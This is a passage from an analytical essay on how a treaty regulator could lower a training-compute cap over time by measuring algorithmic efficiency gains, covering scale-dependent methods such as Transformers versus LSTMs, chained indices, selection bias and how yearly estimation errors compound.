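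The distances between models on a capability scale need checking as well as their order. *Messier* (2026) fitted a similar scale to a separate collection of test results and found a rank correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's index across 74 models, but did not compare the distances. *The Price of Intelligence* shows why the distances matter. Its capability scale used ten anchor benchmarks to connect older and newer models, and six showed signs that models might have trained on the questions. Removing those six left the ranking almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but under one treatment of measurement error it reduced the estimated annual fall in AI prices from 53 to 30 per cent. Under the treatment chosen in advance, the change was smaller and could have been zero.

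A compute multiplier is partly protected against this, because stretching the whole scale evenly would raise Δ*b* and *k* by the same factor and leave the gain unchanged. Uneven stretching could distort the gain, since *k* comes from a few LLaMA models on one part of the scale and the regulator would apply it to the rest. Developers could also influence the result through the scores they report for their own models. In *The Price of Intelligence*, developers had reported 40 per cent of the scores on the anchor benchmarks, compared with 19 per cent on the others.

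Comparisons between distant generations are the least reliable. In the invented case with models P, Q and R, if Q had scored 90 per cent on the old test instead of 88, the estimates for both the new test and model R would rise by 0.2 units, and the estimated gain between P and R would be 3.4 times as large. Having many overlapping models makes such an error less likely, but there were few in the early years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes data from before 2023 from its main analysis because it had only a handful of models from 2019 to 2023.

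A regulator could create more overlap by keeping old models and running them on every new test, which price statisticians can't do with discontinued products. This would work for neighbouring generations, but a ten-year-old model would probably score close to zero on any test that is hard for a new one, and such scores give almost no information about how far apart the two models are.

The existing data are also sparsest for small models, and under a falling cap every new legal model would be small by today's standards. In the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, staff explain that they prioritize testing frontier models, so coverage of smaller ones is patchier, and that few companies with closed models disclose their training compute. A treaty could require developers to report their compute and submit each model for testing, but this would not supply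 the missing figures for the older models at the start of the series.

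## Efficiency gains that depend on the scale of training

Some new training methods save roughly the same proportion of compute in runs of every size, but the most important one of the past decade does not. If every method did, the shortage of data on small models would matter less, because a regulator could measure the gain wherever the data were best and apply it to the cap.

That method is the Transformer, a network design introduced in 2017 and now used in almost all language models. Many earlier models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one word at a time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical study of 103 Transformers and 127 older designs, treated the switch to Transformers as a single multiplier. It estimated the gain at about sevenfold, or nearly two years of ordinary progress, but noted that this could be too low if Transformers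 also made it easier to use more compute.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested whether the efficiency multiplier changes with scale. If a run with the old method uses *C* FLOP, and the new method reaches the same performance with *C* ÷ *f*(*C*), then *f*(*C*) is the multiplier at that scale. A scale-independent improvement has the same *f* at every scale, so one test is enough to find it, while *f* changes with *C* for a scale-dependent improvement. *f* may be undefined at high levels of performance, because some old methods stop improving before they reach those levels.

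### The experiments

Gundlach and colleagues trained three kinds of model on C4, a large collection of web text: an LSTM based on 2017 best practice, a modern Transformer, and a "historical" Transformer without four later improvements, such as a better way of encoding word order. The models were tiny, with at most 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips.

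Even a perfect model cannot predict text without error, so some of the loss is irreducible. The researchers put this part at 1.9 and fitted a curve to the rest:

reducible loss = *A* × *C*^(−α)

| Method | *A* | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Historical Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

A larger α means loss falls faster as compute grows. The two Transformers have similar exponents, so the four later improvements help a large model about as much as a small one. The LSTM has a much smaller exponent, so it falls further behind as training runs get bigger.

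Solving the equation for *C* gives the compute needed to reach any given loss, (*A* ÷ reducible loss)^(1/α). The figures below are calculated from the published parameters.

| Reducible loss | LSTM (FLOP) | Historical Transformer (FLOP) | Modern Transformer (FLOP) | Gain, LSTM to modern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 8.5 × 10^15 | 1.23 × 10^15 | 1.25 × 10^15 | 6.8 |
| 2.5 | 8.4 × 10^17 | 3.9 × 10^16 | 3.4 × 10^16 | 25 |
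| 1.5 | 1.7 × 10^21 | 1.2 × 10^19 | 8.3 × 10^18 | 207 |

The last row is an extrapolation, since no run in the study used that much compute. For the first two rows, the paper reports gains of 7.9 and 29, and rounding can explain why these differ from the table's values. If the coefficients are exact and the exponents are off by up to half a unit in the third decimal place, the first gain could be from 4.3 to 10.8 and the last from 114 to 377. Rounding probably also explains why the modern Transformer appears to need slightly more compute than the historical one in the first row.

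The other large scale-dependent gain in the paper came from correcting the ratio of model size to training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that data should grow as fast as model size, a rule now named after their model, Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues derived *f*(*C*) for this change from the Chinchilla loss formula rather than from their own experiments. Their equation gives a 2.6-fold gain at 10^16 FLOP, almost no gain at 10^19, about 7-fold at 10^23 and about 18-fold at 10^24. A regulator who had set a cap of 10^24 FLOP under the older advice should have lowered it to about 6 × 10^22, but would have left it unchanged after testing the new rule at 10^19.

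In the paper's first version, methods became 6,930 times as efficient between the LSTM and 2023, and 21,400 times as efficient by 2025, at the largest training runs of the time. Most commentary cites these figures, but the current version lowers the 2023 figure to 3,360. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, so the revision more than doubles the factor that the experiments leave unexplained.

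All these totals depend heavily on a small difference between two exponents. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25 per cent either way. When they kept the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, where they had measurements, the 2023 total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they kept the coefficient *A* fixed instead, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, partly because this also changes the losses at the scales they measured.

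Anson Ho of Epoch AI objects to the extrapolation. The experiments behind the first version stopped at 10^18 FLOP, or below 10^17 for LSTMs, and the researchers extended the results to 10^23. The dependence on scale could change over those five orders of magnitude. Ho still finds it plausible that efficiency gains depend on scale. His best guess of tenfold progress a year would imply a millionfold gain over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and the two models do not look different enough to him to explain that.

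For a cap, uncertainty about the size of the effect matters more than uncertainty about its direction. The LSTM fell further behind as training scale increased within the measured range, so a single multiplier is wrong even if the figure of 207 is badly off.

### Separate improvements overlap

Another approach, which might avoid these problems, is to test each improvement separately and multiply the results. Gundlach and colleagues tried this with ablations, which remove one component from a modern model and measure how much more compute it then needs. Small Transformers needed 87 per cent more compute when a normalisation step was placed after each block of the network instead of before it. Replacing plain gradient descent with AdamW, another procedure for adjusting the model's parameters, improved efficiency by a factor of 1.67. Different schedules for the size of those adjustments changed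 efficiency by less than 5 per cent.

Multiplying the separate gains from the LSTM to the modern Transformer gives a factor of 21.7, but comparing the two models directly gives only 7.9. In the first version, the separate gains from the four later Transformer improvements multiplied to 3.4, but the four together gave only 1.3. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that removing one part of a modern system leaves the others badly matched. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in the original car and make the newer engine look like a bigger advance than it was.

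A cap that used the product would be about a third of its proper level. Multiplying worked in earlier sections because each link began with the complete method that the previous link ended with. Every ablation begins with the same modern model and removes a different improvement, so the intermediate compute requirements do not cancel out. To get links that can be multiplied, a regulator would have to add the improvements one at a time and tune each complete recipe. Claims in the papers that introduce new techniques would be an even worse source. Gundlach and colleagues found that these claims are usually much higher than later estimates by other researchers.

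### Links at different levels of performance

Even links between complete methods can fail to multiply if the regulator measures them at different scales. Suppose developers move from method 1 to method 2 and then to method 3. Method 2 can match a method 1 run of *C* FLOP with *C* ÷ *f*₁₂(*C*). Method 3 has to match this smaller run, so the second gain must be the one that applies there:

*f*₁₃(*C*) = *f*₁₂(*C*) × *f*₂₃(*C* ÷ *f*₁₂(*C*))

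This rule follows from the definition of *f*. The three runs use different amounts of compute but reach the same performance. Links therefore multiply exactly if they all refer to the same level of performance, however strongly the gains depend on scale.

A chained gain can be wrong if its links are measured at different losses. On the fitted curves, at a reducible loss of 3.4, the historical Transformer's gain over the LSTM is 6.9 and the modern Transformer's gain over the historical one is 0.98, which multiply to 6.8. At a loss of 1.5, the two gains are 142 and 1.46, which multiply to 207. If a regulator measured each link on the best models of its time, and those models reached a loss of 3.4 for the first link and 1.5 for the second, the links would be 6.9 and 1.46. The chained gain would be 10, which is wrong at both losses.

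Changing the target loss in the NanoGPT speedrun would have the same effect. Unlike chain drift, this error can arise with a single measure of performance.

### Progress without new methods

Scale-dependent gains can also make progress appear to continue after it has stopped. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, gives an example. Suppose that Transformers were *N* times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and 10*N* times as efficient at the scale of 2025. If developers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and never improved their methods again, a comparison with LSTMs would still show a tenfold gain between 2018 and 2025, or 39 per cent a year.

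Gundlach and colleagues make the same calculation with a series of modern Transformers that grow along with the largest training runs. Each is a mixture-of-experts model, which saves arithmetic by sending each piece of text through only a few parts of the network. The models' efficiency multiplier grows by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 when measured against dense Transformers, which use the whole network every time. The models and their training methods are the same in both comparisons.

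The zero depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts models save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues did not test this assumption and took the factor of 2 from other papers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites two studies that found larger gains. One estimated a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and the other a factor of 20 at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates are far apart, but in both the advantage over dense models increases with compute. If that is right, progress against dense Transformers would also seem to continue for as long as training runs grew.

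A regulator could therefore see steady gains in the published data and keep lowering the cap, even though efficiency had not changed at the scale where the cap applies.

### Measuring at the level of the cap

If the purpose of the cap is to hold capability where the first cap set it, the regulator needs the gain at that level of performance. With a starting cap of *C*₀, the rule from the beginning becomes

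cap in year *t* = *C*₀ ÷ *f*₀ₜ(*C*₀)

where *f*₀ₜ compares the methods of year *t* with those of the starting year. By the definition of *f*, this is the compute that the new methods need to match the strongest model that the first cap allowed.

For example, an initial cap of 8.5 × 10^15 FLOP allows a reducible loss of 3.4 when developers have only LSTMs. Once they have the modern Transformer, the cap should be 1.25 × 10^15. If the regulator used the chained gain of 10, the cap would be 8.4 × 10^14, about a third too low. If it used the gain of 207 from models with a loss of 1.5, the cap would be 4.1 × 10^13, and the best Transformer allowed would be no better than an LSTM trained with less than a hundredth of the original cap.

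The regulator can still use yearly links, as long as each one starts from the cap then in force. Each year it finds out how much compute the new methods need to match a run at the old cap, and that amount becomes the new cap. Every link then refers to the same performance, so by the composition rule their product is exact.

This kind of test also takes less compute. In the illustration, training a modern Transformer to the old level takes 15 per cent of the compute that the starting cap allowed. Training an LSTM to the modern Transformer's level of 1.5 would take 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP, about 200,000 times the starting cap. A treaty might forbid such a run, and the regulator would then have to extrapolate from smaller ones. A run at MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, so after a tenfold efficiency gain, a run that reached the old level would cost about a hundred thousand.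 The regulator would need several runs to find the right amount of compute.

Andrej Karpathy's nanochat shows how cheap such a test can become. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, while training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000. The post roughly guesses that this 600-fold fall combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering that raises speed without removing arithmetic, and 8 from better data. Only the algorithms and data would count towards a FLOP cap, and together they give a 40-fold gain in seven years. MIRI's rate of threefold a year would give a gain of nearly 2,200-fold over the same period. The post's guess may be well off. The gain could also be larger at the level of a 10^24 FLOP run, which is far above GPT-2.

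Testing at the old level is also difficult, because researchers have to tune each method for runs of that size, and poor tuning can hide most of a method's advantage. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with plain gradient descent when they used large batches of text, but with the right settings, plain gradient descent came within a factor of 2 of AdamW. Developers who wanted a high cap would have no reason to help the regulator find the best settings.

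### The cost of a fixed standard of living

Economists met the same problem when measuring the cost of maintaining a standard of living. Oulton (2007), in *Chain Indices of the Cost of Living and the Path-Dependence Problem*, gives the example of a 20 per cent rise in food prices. A poor household that spends 60 per cent of its budget on food needs about 12 per cent more money to live as well as before. A modern British household that spends 15 per cent on food needs at most 3 per cent more. The same change in prices therefore raises the cost of living by different amounts for different households.

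If *E*(*p*, *u*) is the least spending that reaches standard of living *u* at prices *p*, the true cost-of-living index introduced earlier is

*E*(*p*₁, *u*) ÷ *E*(*p*₀, *u*)

Economists have proved that this ratio is the same for every *u* only if preferences are *homothetic*, which means that rich and poor households facing the same prices divide their budgets in the same proportions. The function then splits into a part that depends only on prices and a part that depends only on the standard of living, which cancels out. Real households spend a smaller share of their budgets on food as they get richer, a regularity known as Engel's law, so their preferences are not homothetic.

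The same reasoning applies to training if we replace the standard of living with the level of performance and minimum spending with the compute requirement. The efficiency gain is the same at every level of performance only if the compute requirement is the product of two factors, one that depends only on the method and one that depends only on the level. The fitted curves meet this condition only if their exponents are equal. The two Transformers have nearly equal exponents, but the LSTM's is clearly different.

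The theorem also explains path dependence. The weights in a Divisia index are actual spending shares. If a household is getting richer, these shares change with both prices and income, but only the effect of prices belongs in a cost-of-living index. Oulton notes that the Divisia index depends on the path between two years unless preferences are homothetic. A chain of gains from increasingly capable models has the same problem, since each link reflects both a new method and a new level of performance.

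Productivity measurement is a closer parallel, because training is a form of production rather than consumption. Oulton's earlier guide notes that a productivity index can depend on the path when technical progress is biased, that is, when it changes the shape of the relation between inputs and output instead of shifting it evenly. The move from LSTMs to Transformers similarly changed the slope of the scaling curve.

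Oulton proposes replacing the actual spending shares with the shares that households would have chosen at current prices if their standard of living had stayed at its base-year level. The correction needs only the effect of income on each share, not the much more numerous effects of prices, so ordinary statistics are enough. He applied it to 70 product groups in Britain from 1974 to 2004 and found that the choice of base year had a significant effect, even during the low inflation after 1990.

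A similar correction is possible for training. To move a gain from the loss at which someone measured it to the reference loss, multiply it by

(reference loss ÷ measured loss)^(1/α_new − 1/α_old)

where both losses are the reducible part. For the move from the historical to the modern Transformer, the factor is (3.4 ÷ 1.5)^(−0.48), or 0.67. Multiplying the chained gain of 10.1 by 0.67 gives 6.8, the correct gain at the old level. The correction uses only the exponents and not the coefficients, much as Oulton's uses only the effects of income.

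The correction for prices is usually modest. *Measuring growth in consumer welfare with income-dependent preferences* (Jaravel and Lashkari, 2022) found that it lowers the growth of American household consumption from 1955 to 2019 by 0.18 percentage points a year. But for the LSTM and the modern Transformer, correcting the gain from a loss of 1.5 to a loss of 3.4 divides it by 30. With a correction this large, an error in the exponents also has a large effect, so a regulator should use the correction only when it cannot test new methods directly at the old level.

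### Whether a fixed cap would hold

Forethought argues that a hard cap on compute may work better in plans like MIRI's than MIRI assumed. MIRI expects 10^24 FLOP to produce much more capability every year, which is one of its reasons for wanting to prohibit research into better algorithms. But if most past gains came from running a few scale-dependent methods with ever more compute, those gains would have been much smaller under a limit on compute, and there would be less need to restrict research.

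Forethought uses the first version of the MIT paper to compare efficiency gains at two training scales over the same eight years. At the growing scale of the largest runs, the gain was 21,400-fold, or 3.5-fold per year. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, it was only 155-fold, or 1.9-fold per year, and nearly all of that still comes from the switch to Transformers. A treaty that started now would begin with Transformers already in use, so an even smaller part of the measured gain applies to it.

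The comparison would be more convincing at 10^24 FLOP. The Chinchilla correction brings almost no gain at 10^18 FLOP but a large one at MIRI's limit. A new method whose gains depend on scale could also bring a large gain at that limit, as the Transformer did. Forethought accepts that past progress is a weaker guide to future progress if each range of compute has its own pool of possible improvements.

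The experiments also leave out training data, because researchers cannot easily compare losses on different datasets. Ho thinks better data explain much of recent progress, and points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. A cap on compute would not have prevented that improvement.

Some gains may even be larger for small models. Forethought cites a paper claiming that filtering out poor training text helps at low compute but becomes useless or harmful once there is enough compute. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, may be more important. Ho describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. Distillation helps developers catch up with the larger model but does not by itself take them beyond it. MIRI's plan would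 leave existing models above the cap in use, so developers might be able to distil them into legal ones. Measurements on the most capable models would not capture this kind of gain, so the cap would stay too high.

Reinforcement learning now provides much of the reasoning ability of AI models. Forethought thinks its gains probably depend on scale, because a model has to succeed at some tasks before training can reinforce its successes, and small models level off early. But nobody has published a function that relates compute to these gains, so a regulator could not yet include them in an index.

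When scale-dependent gains make a cap more effective, they also increase the benefit of breaking it. In the example with LSTMs and Transformers, the cap falls by a factor of 6.8, but a developer who returned to a run of the original size would multiply its effective compute by 14, because the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run.

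## How errors in yearly estimates build up over ten years

A regulator who measures every gain at the right level of performance will still measure it imprecisely. Published estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold. They differ partly because they measure different things, but most also have wide error ranges, and multiplying ten yearly gains can turn a moderate yearly error into a very large cumulative one.

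### Estimates of the yearly gain

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, the usual source for a threefold yearly gain, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. The researchers used a formula in which loss depends on the size of the model and the amount of training text. They assumed that better methods have the same effect as increasing each of these by a fixed percentage every year, and chose the percentages that best fitted the results of 231 models. The estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not later stages such as reinforcement learning.

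A list of estimates that Anson Ho compiled for Epoch AI in February 2026 gives a much wider 95 per cent interval for the same study with updated data, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. Ho, who co-led the study, now guesses that efficiency improves 10-fold a year when all stages of training are counted, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He holds this view loosely because there is little good data.

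MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives even higher figures, based on models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of several capability levels, it fits a line through the models that set a new record for the least compute used to reach that level. The median of these trends is a 16-fold gain a year, and their weighted mean is about 60-fold. Taking other evidence into account, the post's final estimate is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. These figures measure what the post calls catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to reach a level falls once somebody has reached it, and a cap requires this kind of estimate.

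Critics objected that the result depends on inefficient models. If the first model to reach a level wasted a lot of compute, an ordinary successor will look like a breakthrough. They pointed to Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, but leaving out both lowers the mean only to 44-fold and does not change the median. The method is still unstable, with trends for individual levels ranging from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. In a more extreme example from Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute, which would be a gain of 5^12, or 244 million-fold, a year. It makes no sense to compound a gain over one wasteful run, because it can happen only once.

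The NanoGPT speedrun gives a much lower figure. If its baseline represents the methods of 2019, its total gain of about 35-fold by June 2026 averages 1.7-fold a year, or about 1.6-fold without the improvements that saved time but didn't reduce arithmetic. Contestants all train a small model on the same data, so the figure leaves out better data and any method that helps only in large runs. But it may include some tricks that are useless outside the competition.

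*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is also sceptical of high rates. Apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, it credits better learning algorithms with a gain of probably less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. It also warns against relying on the agreement between three well-known estimates, which all give halving times of 6 to 8 months. One comes from historical pre-training data, another concerns the cost of running models, and the third is a guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which may include better use of hardware. Fourfold a year would compound to 16,000-fold in seven years, which the post finds implausible.

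Estimates published later in 2026 mostly reuse these results. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* combined four older estimates into a gain of 2.5-fold a year, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 7.5. It gives half the weight to the compute needed to run models, because it is about AI systems doing research. The three estimates for training alone average only 1.9-fold, and one of them covers image recognition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists rates from 1.5-fold for small training runs to 10-fold for all stages of training, and uses 3-fold in its own calculation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the 6-fold rate from the Rosetta Stone study. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range of 3-fold to 60-fold and concludes that governments would have to lower compute thresholds as efficiency rises.

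Epoch AI's research list *AI software progress* includes no estimate of the yearly rate later than Ho's. The group's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, gives growth rates for training compute and chip performance but none for software efficiency. It also shows that the best score on the group's capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Estimates from earlier data may therefore be out of date.

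| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | One small model, same data, 2019 to 2026 | 1.6 | – |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Training and running models | 2.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 (95%) |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 | 1.8 to 5.3 (95%, as first published) |
| Ho, for Epoch AI | All stages of training | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |
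| MIRI | Catch-up progress, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 (80%, around a guess of 20) |

### A bias that most estimates share

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, identified a problem that affects almost every estimate based on historical models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* assumed that all developers had equally good methods in any given year. In reality, some developers have better methods than others, and developers decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments.

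If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, some of the gain from their methods is attributed to data, and the estimate of progress is too low. The estimate is too high if developers with better methods usually use less data, which they might do because they can beat their rivals without using more.

Whitfill found one sign that the published rate is too high. Experiments that hold methods constant suggest that loss falls with the amount of data raised to the power of 0.37, but the historical study put this exponent at only about 0.04. The study's estimate of efficiency growth is divided by this exponent, so it may be about nine times too high. Correcting it would reduce a threefold yearly gain to 1.13-fold, and the ten-year gain from 59,000-fold to 3.4-fold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

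Whitfill also simulated the problem using the dataset sizes and dates from the original study, with a true improvement in data efficiency of 1.57-fold a year. The estimate was only 1.18-fold a year when developers with better methods tended to use more data (a correlation of 0.5), and 2.5-fold when they tended to use less (a correlation of −0.5). Over ten years, the true gain would be 90-fold, but the two estimates would give 5-fold and 11,000-fold. The sizes of these errors depend on how much he assumed methods differ between developers, and he advises against taking them too seriously.

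Ho accepts that the criticism could be devastating for his own study. The bias would be especially harmful for a regulator, because running the same regression every year on models from the same companies would probably give much the same error each time. Experiments avoid the bias when the researchers, rather than the developers, decide how much compute and data each method gets.

### Ten years of compounding

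The table below applies three constant rates to a starting cap of 10^24 FLOP. The last column uses MIRI's figures for H100 chips.

| Yearly gain | Gain after ten years | Cap after ten years (FLOP) | Years until the cap reaches 10^22 FLOP | Time for one H100 to reach the ten-year cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 110 | 9.1 × 10^21 | 9.8 | 106 days |
| 3 | 59,000 | 1.7 × 10^19 | 4.2 | 5 hours |
| 10 | 10 billion | 10^14 | 2 | 0.1 seconds |

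If the cap fell by a factor of 1.6 each year, it would stay above MIRI's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP for nearly the whole decade. If it fell tenfold each year, it would reach the threshold after two years and eventually be too low for anyone to enforce.

The uncertainty within a single study is also large. A halving time of 8 months compounds to a gain of about 33,000-fold in ten years. At the ends of the original interval, the gain would be 380 for a halving time of 14 months and 17 million for 5 months. Ho's 80 per cent interval would compound to between 1,000 and 10^17, but he gives that interval for the current rate and does not suggest that gains of 50-fold a year could continue for ten years.

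A regulator could measure each year's gain as it happened instead of guessing the rate ten years ahead, but even retrospective estimates can differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. The speedrun gives a gain of about 35-fold over the same years, and the rough breakdown of nanochat's costs gives 40-fold for algorithms and data together. The three comparisons use different tests and different data, but even for a model as old, small and thoroughly studied as GPT-2, a cap based on the highest figure would be a twentieth of a cap based on the lowest.

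### Random and repeated errors

Errors in a chained index multiply, so they are easier to study as logarithms, which add. If the regulator's estimate of a link is the true gain times e^*u*, then *u* is the error in the logarithm, and over *T* links

ln(estimated gain) = ln(true gain) + *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₜ

with *t* = *T* in the last term. Suppose that the errors average zero, that each has a standard deviation of σ, and that any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The standard deviation of their sum is then

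σ × √(*T* + *T*(*T* − 1)ρ)

In the examples that follow, σ is the logarithm of 1.5, or 0.405. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about two thirds of the estimated links are within a factor of 1.5 of the truth. That would be good accuracy by the standards of the published estimates.

| Correlation between errors in different links | Typical error in the gain after ten years |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | factor of 3.6 |
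| 0.1 | factor of 5.9 |
| 0.25 | factor of 10 |
| 0.5 | factor of 20 |
| 1 (the same error every year) | factor of 58 |

Independent errors partly cancel, because some years come out too high and others too low. The sum of their logarithms typically grows with the square root of the number of links. If each year's estimate is off by a factor of 1.5, which has a natural logarithm of 0.405, the sum after ten years is √10 × 0.405, or 1.28, which corresponds to a factor of 3.6. If the regulator makes the same error every year, the errors don't cancel, and the cumulative estimate is off by a factor of 1.5^10, or 58.

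With a true gain of threefold a year, the correct cap after ten years is 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP. Independent yearly errors would typically put the cap between 4.7 × 10^18 and 6.1 × 10^19 FLOP. If the regulator made the same error every year, the cap would be 2.9 × 10^17 FLOP with each link estimated at 4.5 instead of 3, and 9.8 × 10^20 FLOP with each estimated at 2.

A small repeated error can therefore matter as much as a large random one. Overstating every link by 14 per cent distorts the ten-year total as much as independent errors with a typical size of 50 per cent. The repeated error is also harder to notice, because the yearly figures would look steady, while random errors make them jump around. Under a one-way rule, however, random errors could lower the cap but never raise it.

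Some errors in measuring training efficiency should be close to independent from year to year. One year's experiments might use badly tuned settings, or outsiders might misjudge the compute of a single important model. Other errors are likely to recur, such as selection bias, leaving out later stages of training, and measuring gains at the wrong scale. Developers also train models to do well on popular benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is on untested tasks. Ho suspects this effect is fairly small, but it would push the estimate in the same direction every year.

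### When errors cancel

Errors in neighbouring links can also offset each other exactly. Suppose the regulator estimates the compute requirement of every generation once, on a common scale, and divides each requirement by the next to get the links. If its estimate for year 4 is 50 per cent too high, the link from year 3 to year 4 is a third too low and the link from year 4 to year 5 is 50 per cent too high, so the error cancels when the two links are multiplied.

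Errors in the intermediate years cancel, so only the errors for years 0 and 10 affect the final gain. If each year's estimated requirement has a typical independent error of 1.5×, the ten-year gain has a typical error of e^(√2 × 0.405), or about 1.8×. A single link has the same typical error, so a ten-year comparison is proportionally as accurate as a one-year comparison. Treating the link errors as independent would wrongly give a typical error of 6.1× for a chain of ten links.

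This works only if the regulator uses the same estimate for year 4 in both links. If it remeasures the year 4 models a year later and uses the new figure only in the next link, the two errors no longer match. Doing this every year would raise the typical error to the full 6.1×. A regulator that improves an old estimate therefore has to correct both links that use it, including the one that helped set an earlier cap.

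A change of benchmark causes the same problem. Suppose the old benchmark is saturated by year 5, so the regulator has to use a new one from then on. It needs one estimate for the year 5 models on the old benchmark, to complete the first half of the chain, and another on the new benchmark, to begin the second half. The old benchmark might make these models look more efficient than they are while the new one makes them look less efficient, so four errors affect the total instead of two.

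| Benchmarks used over ten years | Errors that remain | Typical error in the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | factor of 1.8 |
| 2 | 4 | factor of 2.3 |
| 5 | 10 | factor of 3.6 |
| 10 | 20 | factor of 6.1 |

These figures assume that the errors on different benchmarks are independent, but they may tend to be in the same direction. A new benchmark often tests skills that developers have only recently started to train for, so older models do worse on it than their general ability would suggest. If each of five benchmarks overstated the gain across its own period by 20 per cent, the total would be about 2.5 times its true value, even without random error.

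Fitting many benchmarks together, as the Rosetta Stone study does, makes the changeovers less abrupt because several tests overlap at any time. But a common scale removes only errors in the positions of the intermediate generations. If the conversion from capability to compute is wrong, the error grows with the distance between generations. Suppose the regulator underestimates by 10 per cent how much capability a given increase in log compute brings. The regulator would then estimate a true 59,000-fold gain as 200,000-fold, even if every model's position on the capability scale were correct.

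### The averaging bias

A careful regulator would probably collect several estimates of each year's gain and average them. Averaging the multipliers introduces a new bias. Suppose the true gain is 3 and two laboratories are wrong by a factor of 1.5 in opposite directions, so they report 2 and 4.5. The arithmetic mean is 3.25, which is too high even though the errors are proportionally equal. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives √(2 × 4.5) = 3.

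The difference looks harmless for one year. For many estimates whose logarithms have normally distributed errors, the arithmetic mean overstates the gain by a factor of

e^(σ²/2)

With σ at 0.405, this factor is about 1.086. The excess is always upward, so it compounds, and after ten years the estimated cumulative gain is about 2.3 times its true value. The cap would then be less than half its proper level. Collecting more estimates reduces the random error but not this bias.

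Averaging compute requirements instead of multipliers has the opposite effect. If the old requirement was 90 units, the two laboratories would put the new one at 45 and 20 units. The mean is 32.5 units, which implies a gain of only 2.77. Repeating this for ten years would make the cumulative gain too low by a factor of 2.2 and leave the cap too high.

The bias grows quickly as estimates spread out. MIRI averaged the logarithms of its trends to get a gain of about 60-fold a year. Averaging the multipliers with the same weights would have given about 3,600-fold, almost entirely because of one 30,000-fold trend. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also averages the logarithms of its growth rates. Its four estimates are closer together, so averaging their multipliers would raise the yearly gain only from 2.5-fold to 2.66-fold, but that would still make the total 1.8 times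 as large after ten years.

The ten-year total also depends on the averaging method. A regulator who thinks 3-fold and 10-fold yearly gains are equally likely might calculate the ten-year total for each and average them, getting about 5 billion-fold. Nearly all of that comes from the higher rate. Averaging the logarithms of the two rates instead gives about 5.5-fold a year, or about 24 million-fold over ten years.

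### What a better formula can fix

The averaging bias depends on the index formula. Random errors in the multipliers push the Paasche gain up, because it is an arithmetic mean, and the Laspeyres gain down, because it is a harmonic mean. Suppose many targets each have a true gain of threefold a year and independent errors of 1.5×. After ten years, the chained Paasche index would overstate the gain by a factor of about 2.3, and the chained Laspeyres index would understate it by about the same factor. The Törnqvist index avoids the bias because it averages logarithms, and in the Fisher index the two biases almost entirely cancel. This is a reason to prefer the Törnqvist or Fisher index even if developers never change how they divide their compute.

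A formula that spreads its weight over many targets also reduces random error. With ten equally weighted targets and an independent error of 1.5× in each multiplier, the typical error of a ten-year chain falls from 3.6× to 1.5×. The real reduction is probably smaller, because the multipliers for different targets often depend on the same information. If a developer reports only two thirds of the compute a model used, every target the model reaches will appear to need a third less compute, however the targets are weighted.

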